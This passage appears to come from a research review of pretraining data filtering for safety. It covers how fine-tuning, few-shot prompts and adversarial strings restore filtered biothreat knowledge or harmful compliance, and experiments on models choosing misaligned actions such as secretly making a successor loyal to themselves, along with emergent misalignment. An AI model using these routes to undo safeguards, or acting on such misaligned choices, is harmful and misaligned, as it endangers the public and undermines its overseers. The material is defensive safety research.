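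Training programs keep a running record of earlier adjustments and use it to shape the next one. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for the two kinds of step. When they used a single record in a small model, the PubMed loss before fine-tuning was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 with separate records. Almost all of the extra loss disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps, so the suppression was weaker than it first appeared. Using a single record also made the model far worse at biology.

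They measured recovery on PubMed papers, as Rathi and Radford had. For the 1.03-billion-parameter models, matching the unfiltered model's loss took:

| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

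Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model recovered in two or three steps and the model with suppression in about 51. RMU delayed recovery by only about one step, even though it had raised the PubMed loss far more than filtering had. RMU did better than document filtering here but worse in Rathi and Radford's experiment, probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to an already filtered model.

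The model that had never trained on medical documents recovered almost at once, and the hardest to restore was one that training had pushed away from medicine. These results don't fit the simple idea that suppression only hides knowledge while filtering leaves a deeper gap, because the filtered model should then have been the hardest to restore.

The timing of the suppression seems to matter a lot. In a model with 521 million parameters, interleaving suppression with pretraining made recovery take 13.5 times as many tokens as filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi instead applied gradient ascent to the finished filtered model, using the same medical documents, recovery took only 1.06 times as many. Suppression that begins after pretraining may be shallow because nothing else in the model depends on it. During pretraining, ordinary training continues after every suppression step, so the model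 may develop in a way that makes medical knowledge harder to add. Nobody has examined the models' internal activity to test this explanation. Even the most resistant model recovered after training on about 0.01% as many tokens as were in its pretraining data.

### Whether the medicine returns with the text loss

A model can lower its PubMed loss just by learning how biomedical papers are written, including their section order and standard phrases about patients and controls. It may still be unable to match drugs to the diseases they treat.

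Glarou and Jaggi checked for this at three of their four model sizes. They tested each model on medical questions when it first matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss. They gave the model each question without answer options and measured how low a probability it assigned to the correct answer. The table shows how much worse each 521-million-parameter model did than the unfiltered one, so zero would mean a full recovery.

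| Method | Before fine-tuning | When the PubMed loss had recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After a few steps of fine-tuning, the document-filtered model had fully regained its ability to predict medical papers but had become slightly worse at answering medical questions. The same happened at the two smaller sizes. The fine-tuning apparently taught these models the style of medical papers without restoring much medical knowledge.

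Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the extra damage from RMU, leaving the model about as bad at medical questions as the one with filtering alone. The contrast between hidden and absent knowledge is clearer on these questions, which measure factual knowledge more directly, than it is in the PubMed loss.

Some medical knowledge may have returned without showing up in this test, because training on papers seems to make a model worse at short answers in general. The document-filtered model's disadvantage on questions outside medicine and biology also grew, from 0.06 to 0.15. For the model with suppression, the disadvantage grew from 0.28 to 0.71, so part of that model's remaining weakness in medicine probably comes from its longer fine-tuning.

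Glarou and Jaggi did not publish this comparison for their largest models, but they fine-tuned those models on up to 16 million tokens. At the end of fine-tuning, the model with suppression still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered model, and the same as the token-filtered one. Suppression's advantage over token filtering may therefore be temporary.

The protein models with 650 million parameters recovered the practical skill of ranking viral mutations first, after 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs. They needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover their ability to predict viral sequences. Viral proteins may have no common style that a model can learn from a few examples. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a particular virus family to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalise from other families. How well prediction loss indicates knowledge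 therefore depends on the subject.

### Why one model needed 100,000 tokens and another more than 305 million

The 6.9-billion-parameter models had still not caught up after training on about 3,000 times as much text as the document-filtered medical model needed to do so. The table puts the main results on one scale. For the medical and biothreat models, compute is calculated as 6 × N × D, and prices are taken from the protein study.

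| Filtered model and what it regained | Fine-tuning tokens | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters: text loss | 0.10 million | 0.0006 | 0.2 cents |
| The same with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 0.013 | 4 cents |
| Viral proteins, 3 billion: ranking of mutations | about 260–390 million | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |
| Viral proteins, 3 billion: sequence prediction | about 790–1,310 million | 14–24 | $47–79 |
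| Biothreat text, 6.9 billion: factual questions, not fully regained | more than 305 million | more than 12.6 | more than $42 |

Much of the difference between the medical and biothreat results probably comes from how recovery was measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with factual questions. When the medical models' text loss had recovered, their answers to factual questions still had not. If O'Brien and colleagues had used loss on virology papers as their target, their filtered models might have reached it very early.

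The medical model also had less to relearn. After filtering, its PubMed loss was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, meaning it gave the correct next token about a fifth less probability on average. Medicine is a broad subject, and a corpus without it still contains plenty of biology, chemistry and public health. The biothreat questions, by contrast, required specialised facts that ordinary web pages seldom mention, and filtering had reduced scores to chance on the version without answer options.

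The filtered models also had different baselines to match. The unfiltered model in the medical experiment trained on about 20 billion tokens, and the one in the biothreat experiment on 550 billion. A small model with little training doesn't learn much medicine, so a filtered model can match it quickly. The fine-tuning data in the medical experiment also closely resembled the test, because the models trained on PubMed papers and then had to predict more PubMed papers. All of the fine-tuning text helps a model predict a paper's wording, but a particular fact about a virus may appear in that text only once.

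These explanations would be fairly easy to test, because the biothreat models are public. Researchers could fine-tune them on most of the WMDP papers, hold back the rest, and track both the loss on the held-back papers and the accuracy on factual questions. If the loss recovered after a few steps and the accuracy did not, the choice of measure would explain most of the difference. If both recovered slowly, the subject, the filter or the size of the models would be a more likely cause.

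### Whether larger models cost more to restore

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover the filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with model size and noted that their result conflicts with Rathi and Radford's.

The two groups scaled up their training differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, as developers usually do, so the total against which they measured recovery grew as well. Maiwald and colleagues used the same 315 billion tokens at every size. Glarou and Jaggi scaled up the way Rathi and Radford did, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and also published the number of tokens that recovery took. Their results for document filtering show how much the choice matters:

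| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.0058% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0027% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0012% |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

The share fell more than tenfold, while the number of tokens hardly changed. With suppression during pretraining, the number of tokens rose from 0.39 million at the smallest size to 2.09 million at the largest, while the share fell from 0.017% to 0.010%. One could report this as rising resistance based on the number of tokens, or as falling resistance based on the share.

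In the protein models, the number of tokens needed for recovery increased between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Recovering sequence prediction took roughly 260 to 390 million tokens at the smaller size and 920 million to 1.05 billion at the larger, based on token counts converted from exaFLOPs. The 3-billion-parameter model took 790 million to 1.31 billion tokens, which includes the whole range for the 650-million-parameter model, so it is unclear whether the increase continued. Mutation ranking gives some reason to think it did, since recovery took about 130 to 260 million tokens with 650 million parameters and 260 to 390 million with 3 billion.

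The different ways of scaling up therefore don't account for the whole disagreement. Document-filtered medical models needed about the same number of tokens to recover at every size, while protein models needed more as they grew. This difference most likely comes from how much the filter took away. The gap in PubMed loss was nearly the same in the two largest medical models, at 0.23 and 0.21, but in the protein models the gap widened with each increase in size. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models improved more with each step, but they had a larger gap to close. Both Maiwald and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model of each kind, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

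An attacker needs the total compute to restore filtered knowledge, whatever share of pretraining it represents. That total rose with model size in both experiments, at least partly because larger models use more compute per token. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the open-weight model that O'Brien and colleagues used to write their blocklist.

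## Filtering toxic and harmful text

The filters for biothreat papers, medicine and viral proteins all aimed to keep facts out of a model. Developers also filter abusive and otherwise harmful text, usually to make the model produce less of it rather than to limit its knowledge. Experiments on this kind of filtering mostly measure how often a model writes toxic text (insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people) or complies with harmful requests.

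### Less toxic writing, weaker recognition

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a collection of unfinished passages for testing how often a model continues them with toxic text. The researchers found that further pretraining on selected data made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but some prompts still led to it. They questioned whether a language model can ever fully forget the toxic text in its pretraining data.

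Filtering avoids that problem by removing the text before the model sees it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured what this does to models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed everything above a chosen toxicity score. They then tested how much toxic text each model wrote and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic text. These are the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, compared with a model trained on all of it:

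| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic writing | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic writing, but the resulting model was also the worst at recognising toxicity. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a set of hate speech examples designed to be hard to classify. On its hardest round, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while on the two easier datasets it fell by less than 2 points. The model did worse even after fine-tuning on labelled hate speech, so the filter had apparently removed something that the fine-tuning did not replace.

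The strictest filter also removed two-fifths of the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less data may explain why scores on unrelated questions fell too. Having less data is a weaker explanation for the models' reduced ability to recognize toxic text, because that ability improved even when a quality filter removed more than half of the corpus.

Toxic writing fell by 52.1% on average, but there were large differences between prompts. The score for toxic continuations fell from 41.8 to 19.8 with harmless openings and from 84.6 to 55.0 with toxic ones. The most heavily filtered model was therefore still more likely to write toxic text after a toxic opening than the unfiltered model was after a harmless one.

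The overall mix of text may also have affected the score. When Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia from another corpus, toxic writing rose by 4.2%, although Wikipedia was only about 2% of the text and removing it added no abuse. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so the rise could be chance. But it would make sense if pretraining sets how probable each style of writing is, and removing Wikipedia made the encyclopaedic style slightly less probable.

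The researchers used Perspective API both to select the documents to remove and to score the models' output. The filter therefore removed the same kind of text that the evaluation counted as toxic, and human readers might have seen a smaller improvement. They note that the API wrongly flags some neutral text and reflects the values of the people who labelled its training data.

They concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text over reducing its tendency to write it, because later methods can address that tendency. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model that has read more toxic text.

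### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4 and varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up from 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall. They trained two models for each mixture.

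The models continued 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from Toxigen, which contains harmless and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. Without further treatment, output generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose, up to 20%.

The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful and unbiased. Another was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They looked for directions in that activity that distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and pushed the activity of 30 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) away from toxicity. They also tried two kinds of post-training: fine-tuning on demonstrations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains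 a model to favour the better of two responses. The table compares the clean models with those whose data was 10% toxic:

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
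| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before any treatment, the models trained on some toxic text were more toxic than those trained on clean data, but they were less toxic after every treatment. The difference is only about 2 points after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but large after steering and DPO. A developer who chose the pretraining data by the base model's toxicity would have picked the clean data and had a more toxic model after any of these treatments.

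Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, which seems too strong, especially for open weights. Steering works only while the model is running, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out and use the model that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4. DPO does change the weights, but the researchers did not fine-tune the models afterwards to see whether the lower toxicity would last. They had reason to doubt it, since their idea came partly from earlier findings that training like DPO bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it.

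Another test used an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the model trained on 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

### Does a clearer internal direction explain the result?

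Li and colleagues explain their result with geometry. A language model represents far more features of text than its internal activity has dimensions, so it has to store several features along overlapping directions. If a model has rarely seen toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the directions for more common features, and steering away from toxicity would disturb those as well. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

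Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, so the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it points the same way as another or exactly the opposite way.

Suppose a model's activity has only two dimensions. The direction for toxicity is (1, 0) and the direction for religion as a subject is (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. If a developer pushes the activity 5 units away from toxicity, the model's measure of religion changes by 5 × 0.8 = 4 units, and the model may represent the text's subject less accurately. Now suppose that in a second model, trained on more abusive text, the direction for religion is (0.2, 0.98). The overlap is only 0.2, so the same push changes the measure of religion by 1 unit. The developer could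 therefore push the second model's activity four times as far from toxicity with the same side effect.

The researchers first looked for this effect in a tiny transformer that represented twelve features in four dimensions. Each feature was a short artificial sequence. Features that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions than the rest. As the researchers added more examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

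Linear probes trained on each attention head of the OLMo models classified statements as toxic or harmless. Their average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, and more heads had exceptionally accurate probes. Of the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction in each model, about 11 were toxic in the model trained on 4chan, compared with about 6 in the clean model.

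These tests are good evidence that toxic data makes toxicity easier to detect in a model's activations, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, which depends on how much the direction for toxicity overlaps with the directions for other features. The researchers measured that overlap only in the tiny transformer. A probe can detect toxicity accurately even if steering along its direction would also change other features.

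The side effects of steering are a more direct test. If the toxicity direction is less entangled in the model trained with 10% toxic data, steering should harm that model's predictions of ordinary web text less. But strong steering raised its loss on such text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the model trained on clean data. This comparison may be unfair, because the same setting may steer one model further than the other.

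Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. With medium steering, the model trained on toxic data had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. Its Toxigen score was much lower, 8.2 against 19.8, but its RealToxicityPrompts score was slightly higher, 14.3 against 13.3. With lighter steering, the model trained on toxic data did better on both tests and on loss. It scored 16.3 on Toxigen and 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 28.3 and 20.4 at a loss of 2.72. Toxic data improved the trade-off between toxicity and loss, though less consistently than one would expect from the geometry.

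The models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving up to 25% toxic data, but steering worked best at 10%, so a clearer direction also can't be the whole explanation. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean models. Perhaps a stronger tendency to write abuse eventually outweighs the benefit of representing it clearly. The best share of toxic data would then depend on the model and the data, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

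### Filtering alone and filtering with replacements

In *Safety Pretraining*, researchers tried to teach a model about harmful material without training it on the original text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and rated the web text for their training data from 0 (entirely safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text in the middle of the scale to explain the harm. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows. The researchers turned text rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into articles about why the request was wrong.

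The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. For base models, they rewrote the requests as unfinished text. The model trained on ordinary data completed 44% of these harmfully, compared with 11% for the model trained with all the replacements. The researchers describe every model's rate as close to zero after instruction training that included examples of refusals. But they also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled with further training, to 38.8%, which implies it was about 10% before.

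That further training was a single round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. It contained nothing harmful, but the models became much more compliant with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals | 25.1% |
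| The same with refusals and moral articles | 20.0% |

Filtering alone gave the worst result. The researchers suggest that a model which has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but the 5-point difference comes from one model of each kind. A safer conclusion is that strict filtering gave no protection once the mathematics training had weakened the refusals. The models must already have been able to write harmful answers, because the mathematics problems could not have taught them how.

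The lower rates in the rest of the table do not show that removing harmful text helped. The refusals are examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted, so training on them unsurprisingly produced more of it. To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers needed a model trained on all the original web text plus the same rewritten text, refusals and articles. They did not include such a model, which might have done just as well.

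The lowest rate, about 8%, came from a version trained on harmful passages with a special tag scattered through them. As the model writes, a search method called SafeBeam discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. When the researchers added the tags only during instruction training, the rate after mathematics training was about 30%, so the association between the tag and harmful text lasted much better when the model learned it in pretraining. But as with steering, anyone with the weights can skip the search.

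### Direct attacks on a filtered model

While mathematics training shows what an ordinary user might do by accident, O'Brien and colleagues tested what an attacker could do deliberately. They used two instruction-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text.

For the fine-tuning attacks, the researchers trained each model on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers, going through the data five times in 1,218 steps. They then gave the models 250 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and GPT-4o graded the responses on whether the model tried to comply and whether the answer was specific and correct. They also tried putting worked examples of harmful requests and answers in the prompt.

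On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and not consistently. They were substantially more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Two other attacks, adding a general-purpose string to every request and disturbing the models' internal activity, had little success against either kind.

In the biothreat experiments, filtered models had still not caught up after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant papers. Here, an eighth as many steps removed most of any benefit from filtering. The comparison is rough, because the biothreat models were four times as large and had to answer factual questions. But the few-shot result does not depend on the amount of training. The examples in the prompt could show the model what kind of answer to give, but they could hardly have taught it how to answer 250 other requests, so it must already have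 had that ability.

It is harder to explain why the filtered model was more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. A model that has read little harmful text may continue a series of harmful questions and answers as it would any other pattern, because it doesn't recognize them as a reason to refuse. This would fit the weaker recognition that Longpre and colleagues found. But there was only one pair of models, so some other difference between them could also be the cause.

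Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly under fine-tuning in the biothreat experiments, was effective here, with or without latent adversarial training. Another defence, training the models on answers that complied with harmful requests but gave wrong information, was largely ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that any of these results extend to large, state-of-the-art models.

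### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* studies models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The models first received safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. This material was the rewritten text and refusals from the *Safety Pretraining* project, sometimes with the harmfulness tags. The model that never received it shows the effect of filtering alone.

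That model's poor performance with ordinary sampling agrees with the *Safety Pretraining* result, but the two findings are not fully independent because the groups share several researchers and used much of the same data. The experiment also had no model trained on unfiltered text, so it shows that training on safe text alone is worse than training on safe text with added safety material, but not whether it is worse than training without filtering.

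The effect of timing partly persisted after later training. With ordinary sampling, the model that started at 60% was among the safest until the mathematics training. After that, the models that had started at 0% or 20% were safer. Late additions to pretraining also lost some of their effect in the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

Starting earlier also means training on more safety material. A model that starts at the outset gets it throughout all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% gets it only during the last 240 billion. The researchers reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which is true of the results with ordinary sampling. They suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first, so that the safety material can build on them, but they did not test this.

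With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to attacks that used a specially chosen string of characters. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the others. Without an attack, SafeBeam worked best with the model that started at 0%. The best starting point therefore depends on which threat a developer considers more important.

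### What the results suggest about the models

None of these experiments shows that filtering removed a harmful tendency. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote much less toxic text by default, but they still often continued toxic openings with more toxic text. Of the four states, this best fits a tendency that is present but rarely triggered. The same models also seem to have lacked some knowledge, because they were worse at recognising subtle hate speech even after fine-tuning.

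In experiments by Li and colleagues, the model trained only on C4 had a tendency to produce toxic text, and such output was not rare, at least on prompts chosen to elicit it. The steered models had low toxicity scores, but steering is what philosophers call a mask, because it suppresses the tendency without removing it from the weights. After DPO, the low scores could mean either that the tendency was weaker or that later training would bring it back.

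The strictly filtered model in *Safety Pretraining* is a clearer case of a harmful tendency that is present but rarely triggered. It complied with almost no harmful requests after instruction training, but with 43.8% of them after training on some mathematics. The model trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral articles had a weaker tendency, which still appeared in a fifth of the tests after mathematics training. The filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues attacked is another case of a rarely triggered tendency, since it gave harmful answers when the prompt included examples.

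In the timing experiment, the effect of the early additions to pretraining lasted through both instruction and mathematics training, so the additions probably changed the models' dispositions as well as their default behaviour. But this fine-tuning was mild, and the effect might not survive training on harmful answers.

All the models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one might recognise harmful requests from much less text. The tests also varied widely in severity, from a toxic opening sentence to more than a thousand steps of harmful training, so we cannot rank the methods by comparing percentages across papers.

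The automatic graders also measured different things. Perspective API would give a low toxicity score to polite, accurate instructions for a crime, while a grader that measures compliance with harmful requests would mark them as harmful. An insult in reply to an ordinary question would get the opposite result. Filtering could therefore reduce toxic language without affecting compliance, so studies of toxicity and studies of compliance may report different effects without contradicting each other.

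None of these studies measured how much fine-tuning it would take to undo the effect of filtering. A researcher could measure this by pretraining two models, one on all the web text and one on the filtered version, and giving both the same refusal training. The researcher would then fine-tune each model on harmful answers, testing it every few steps, to see how much training the filtered model needs to match the unfiltered model's rate of compliance. If it needed only a few dozen examples, filtering would have done little more than change the model's default behaviour.

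## Filtering text about misbehaving AI

A filter for abusive posts removes examples of the output that a developer wants to prevent. Text about AI systems might influence a model less directly. The web contains many novels, film reviews and research papers in which an AI deceives its makers or resists being switched off. A model may learn from this text how an AI behaves, then behave the same way once its developer tells it that it is an AI. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. If he is right, removing such text might change a model's tendencies.

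### How descriptions could become behaviour

A base model can continue a text as many different characters. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" makes some of them more probable than others. If c stands for a character, the chance of a misaligned action is:

P(misaligned | AI) = Σ P(c | AI) × P(misaligned | c)

The sum runs over all the characters the model might continue as. Suppose there are only two: a scheming machine from science fiction, which picks the misaligned action 80% of the time, and dutiful office software, which picks it 10% of the time. If the prompt makes both equally likely, the overall rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. If a filter removes much of the science fiction and the scheming machine's probability drops to 30%, the overall rate falls to 31%. Both characters still behave as before, and the model could still write the scheming machine's part if prompted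 to.

The hypothesis therefore holds only if text about AI changes which character a base model simulates when a prompt describes it as an AI, and if that change survives post-training. Post-training makes a helpful assistant far more probable, whatever the pretraining data contained.

### The experiment

Tice and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran the first controlled test, comparing models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. To score the models, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI safety texts. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the options.

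The right answers are easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

The filter used word lists to remove any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues wanted to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, so they accepted many false positives. For example, the filter removed a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the data for midtraining, or annealing. They replaced the removed documents by repeating others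 from the corpus.

Other models trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their data. In these documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, an AI faces a situation from one of the test questions and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. Each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts had about 2,800 documents showing each action. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

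The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns cover the article questions after post-training, first without a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), then with one telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
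|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| All text and misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| All text and aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| AI text filtered out, aligned documents added | 4% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

### Removing text and adding text

Filtering alone lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. This is good evidence that text about AI affects the answers, but it doesn't show that stories about misbehaving AI were responsible, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI. To isolate the effect of the unfavourable stories, a developer would have to remove only those.

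Adding misaligned documents tests the effect of such stories more directly, and the effect was small. About 5.5 billion extra tokens of them raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions, which the documents were written for, and made no real difference on the textbook questions. Perhaps the web already contains so much of this material that more has little effect. But the base model's rates rose on both sets when the misaligned documents appeared only in midtraining, to 67% on the article questions and 60% on the textbook questions. When the documents appeared in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end, the rates were 74% and 68%.

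Each question has two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored 45%, meaning it chose the well-behaved option slightly more often, and the model with misaligned documents spread throughout its training scored 51%, which is close to chance. Of the models trained on misaligned documents, only those given them late in training chose the misaligned options clearly more than half the time.

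The unfiltered model was also the most prone to favour an option because of its position. This pulls its score towards 50%, since each question appears in both orders. The effect is probably small, because on most prompts the base models picked the first option 40% to 60% of the time, and a bias of that size would shift a score of 45% by only about a point.

The filtered model's 31% is further from 50%, so it was not just guessing. It may have answered based on how people behave in ordinary text, where most employees do not secretly sabotage their employers. But in a personality test that asked the models to answer as an AI, its answers moved closer to chance, and it scored higher than the unfiltered model on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had not learned well how an AI system should behave. Filtering made its answers look better on one test and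 worse on another, which is evidence against a general improvement in its tendencies.

Adding aligned documents had a far larger effect than filtering. It lowered the rate from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook ones, even though all the unfavourable text stayed in the corpus. Tice and colleagues conclude that including good examples matters more than removing bad ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the added documents covered the same situations as the test and the filter was a crude list of words. Still, a developer choosing between these two methods would have little reason to prefer filtering.

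Tice and colleagues also combined filtering with adding aligned documents. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 4% in the model with aligned documents throughout, and from 6% to 2% when the documents came only in midtraining. When they came at the very end, filtering raised the rate from 1% to 3%. Tice and colleagues call the gains marginal and not worth the trouble of filtering a whole corpus. The fall from 9% to 4% removes more than half of the remaining misaligned choices, but this matters much less after post-training, when the effect of filtering ranged from 4 points better to 3 points worse, depending on the system prompt and on when the documents were added.

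### What later training changed

Post-training reduced the differences between the models without removing them. The model with aligned documents had a 36-point advantage over the unfiltered model before post-training and a 22-point advantage after it. The advantage from filtering alone fell from 14 points to 4 without a system prompt, but was 10 points with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

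Most of this narrowing came from the unfiltered model, which improved by 10 points while the filtered one stayed at 31%. The model with aligned documents got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that their post-training data caused this, because its safety examples dealt with toxic or dangerous user requests rather than deception and power-seeking, which the test covers.

An early public draft reported a more dramatic result. After post-training, the models were trained further on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. The unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents returned to their rates from before post-training, while the other two kept their low rates. If this had held up, it would have been strong evidence that post-training only hides a tendency from pretraining, and that harmless fine-tuning can bring it back.

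The researchers have withdrawn the earlier claim and now think they mistook noise for a pattern. The published paper describes a longer test, with 728 million tokens and a slightly different mix, in which the models generally stayed at the rates they had reached after post-training.

Tice and colleagues interpret the new result as a sign that alignment pretraining, their name for adding such documents, robustly changes a model's tendencies. The result only partly supports this. The unfiltered model also kept its improvement from post-training, so the test is no evidence that changes made in pretraining last longer than changes made in post-training. The test also used data unrelated to how an AI should behave, so it was a weak check of whether either kind of change lasts.

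Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixes consistently did better than the others. The model whose pretraining mix included aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when it was fine-tuned on the financial advice and asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

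This fine-tuning shows that the low rate was fragile. It doesn't prove that the aligned model already had a hidden harmful tendency, because the fine-tuning itself introduced bad behaviour. If a model's disposition includes how stable its behaviour is when its weights change, neither filtering nor the added documents improved that stability.

### A changed prior or a learned answer

Tice and colleagues interpret their results as a change in the alignment prior, or how a base model tends to act when it plays an AI. The models may instead have just learned how to answer this kind of question. A document about an AI that chooses to be honest with its developers nearly supplies the answer to a test question about whether an AI should be honest with its developers.

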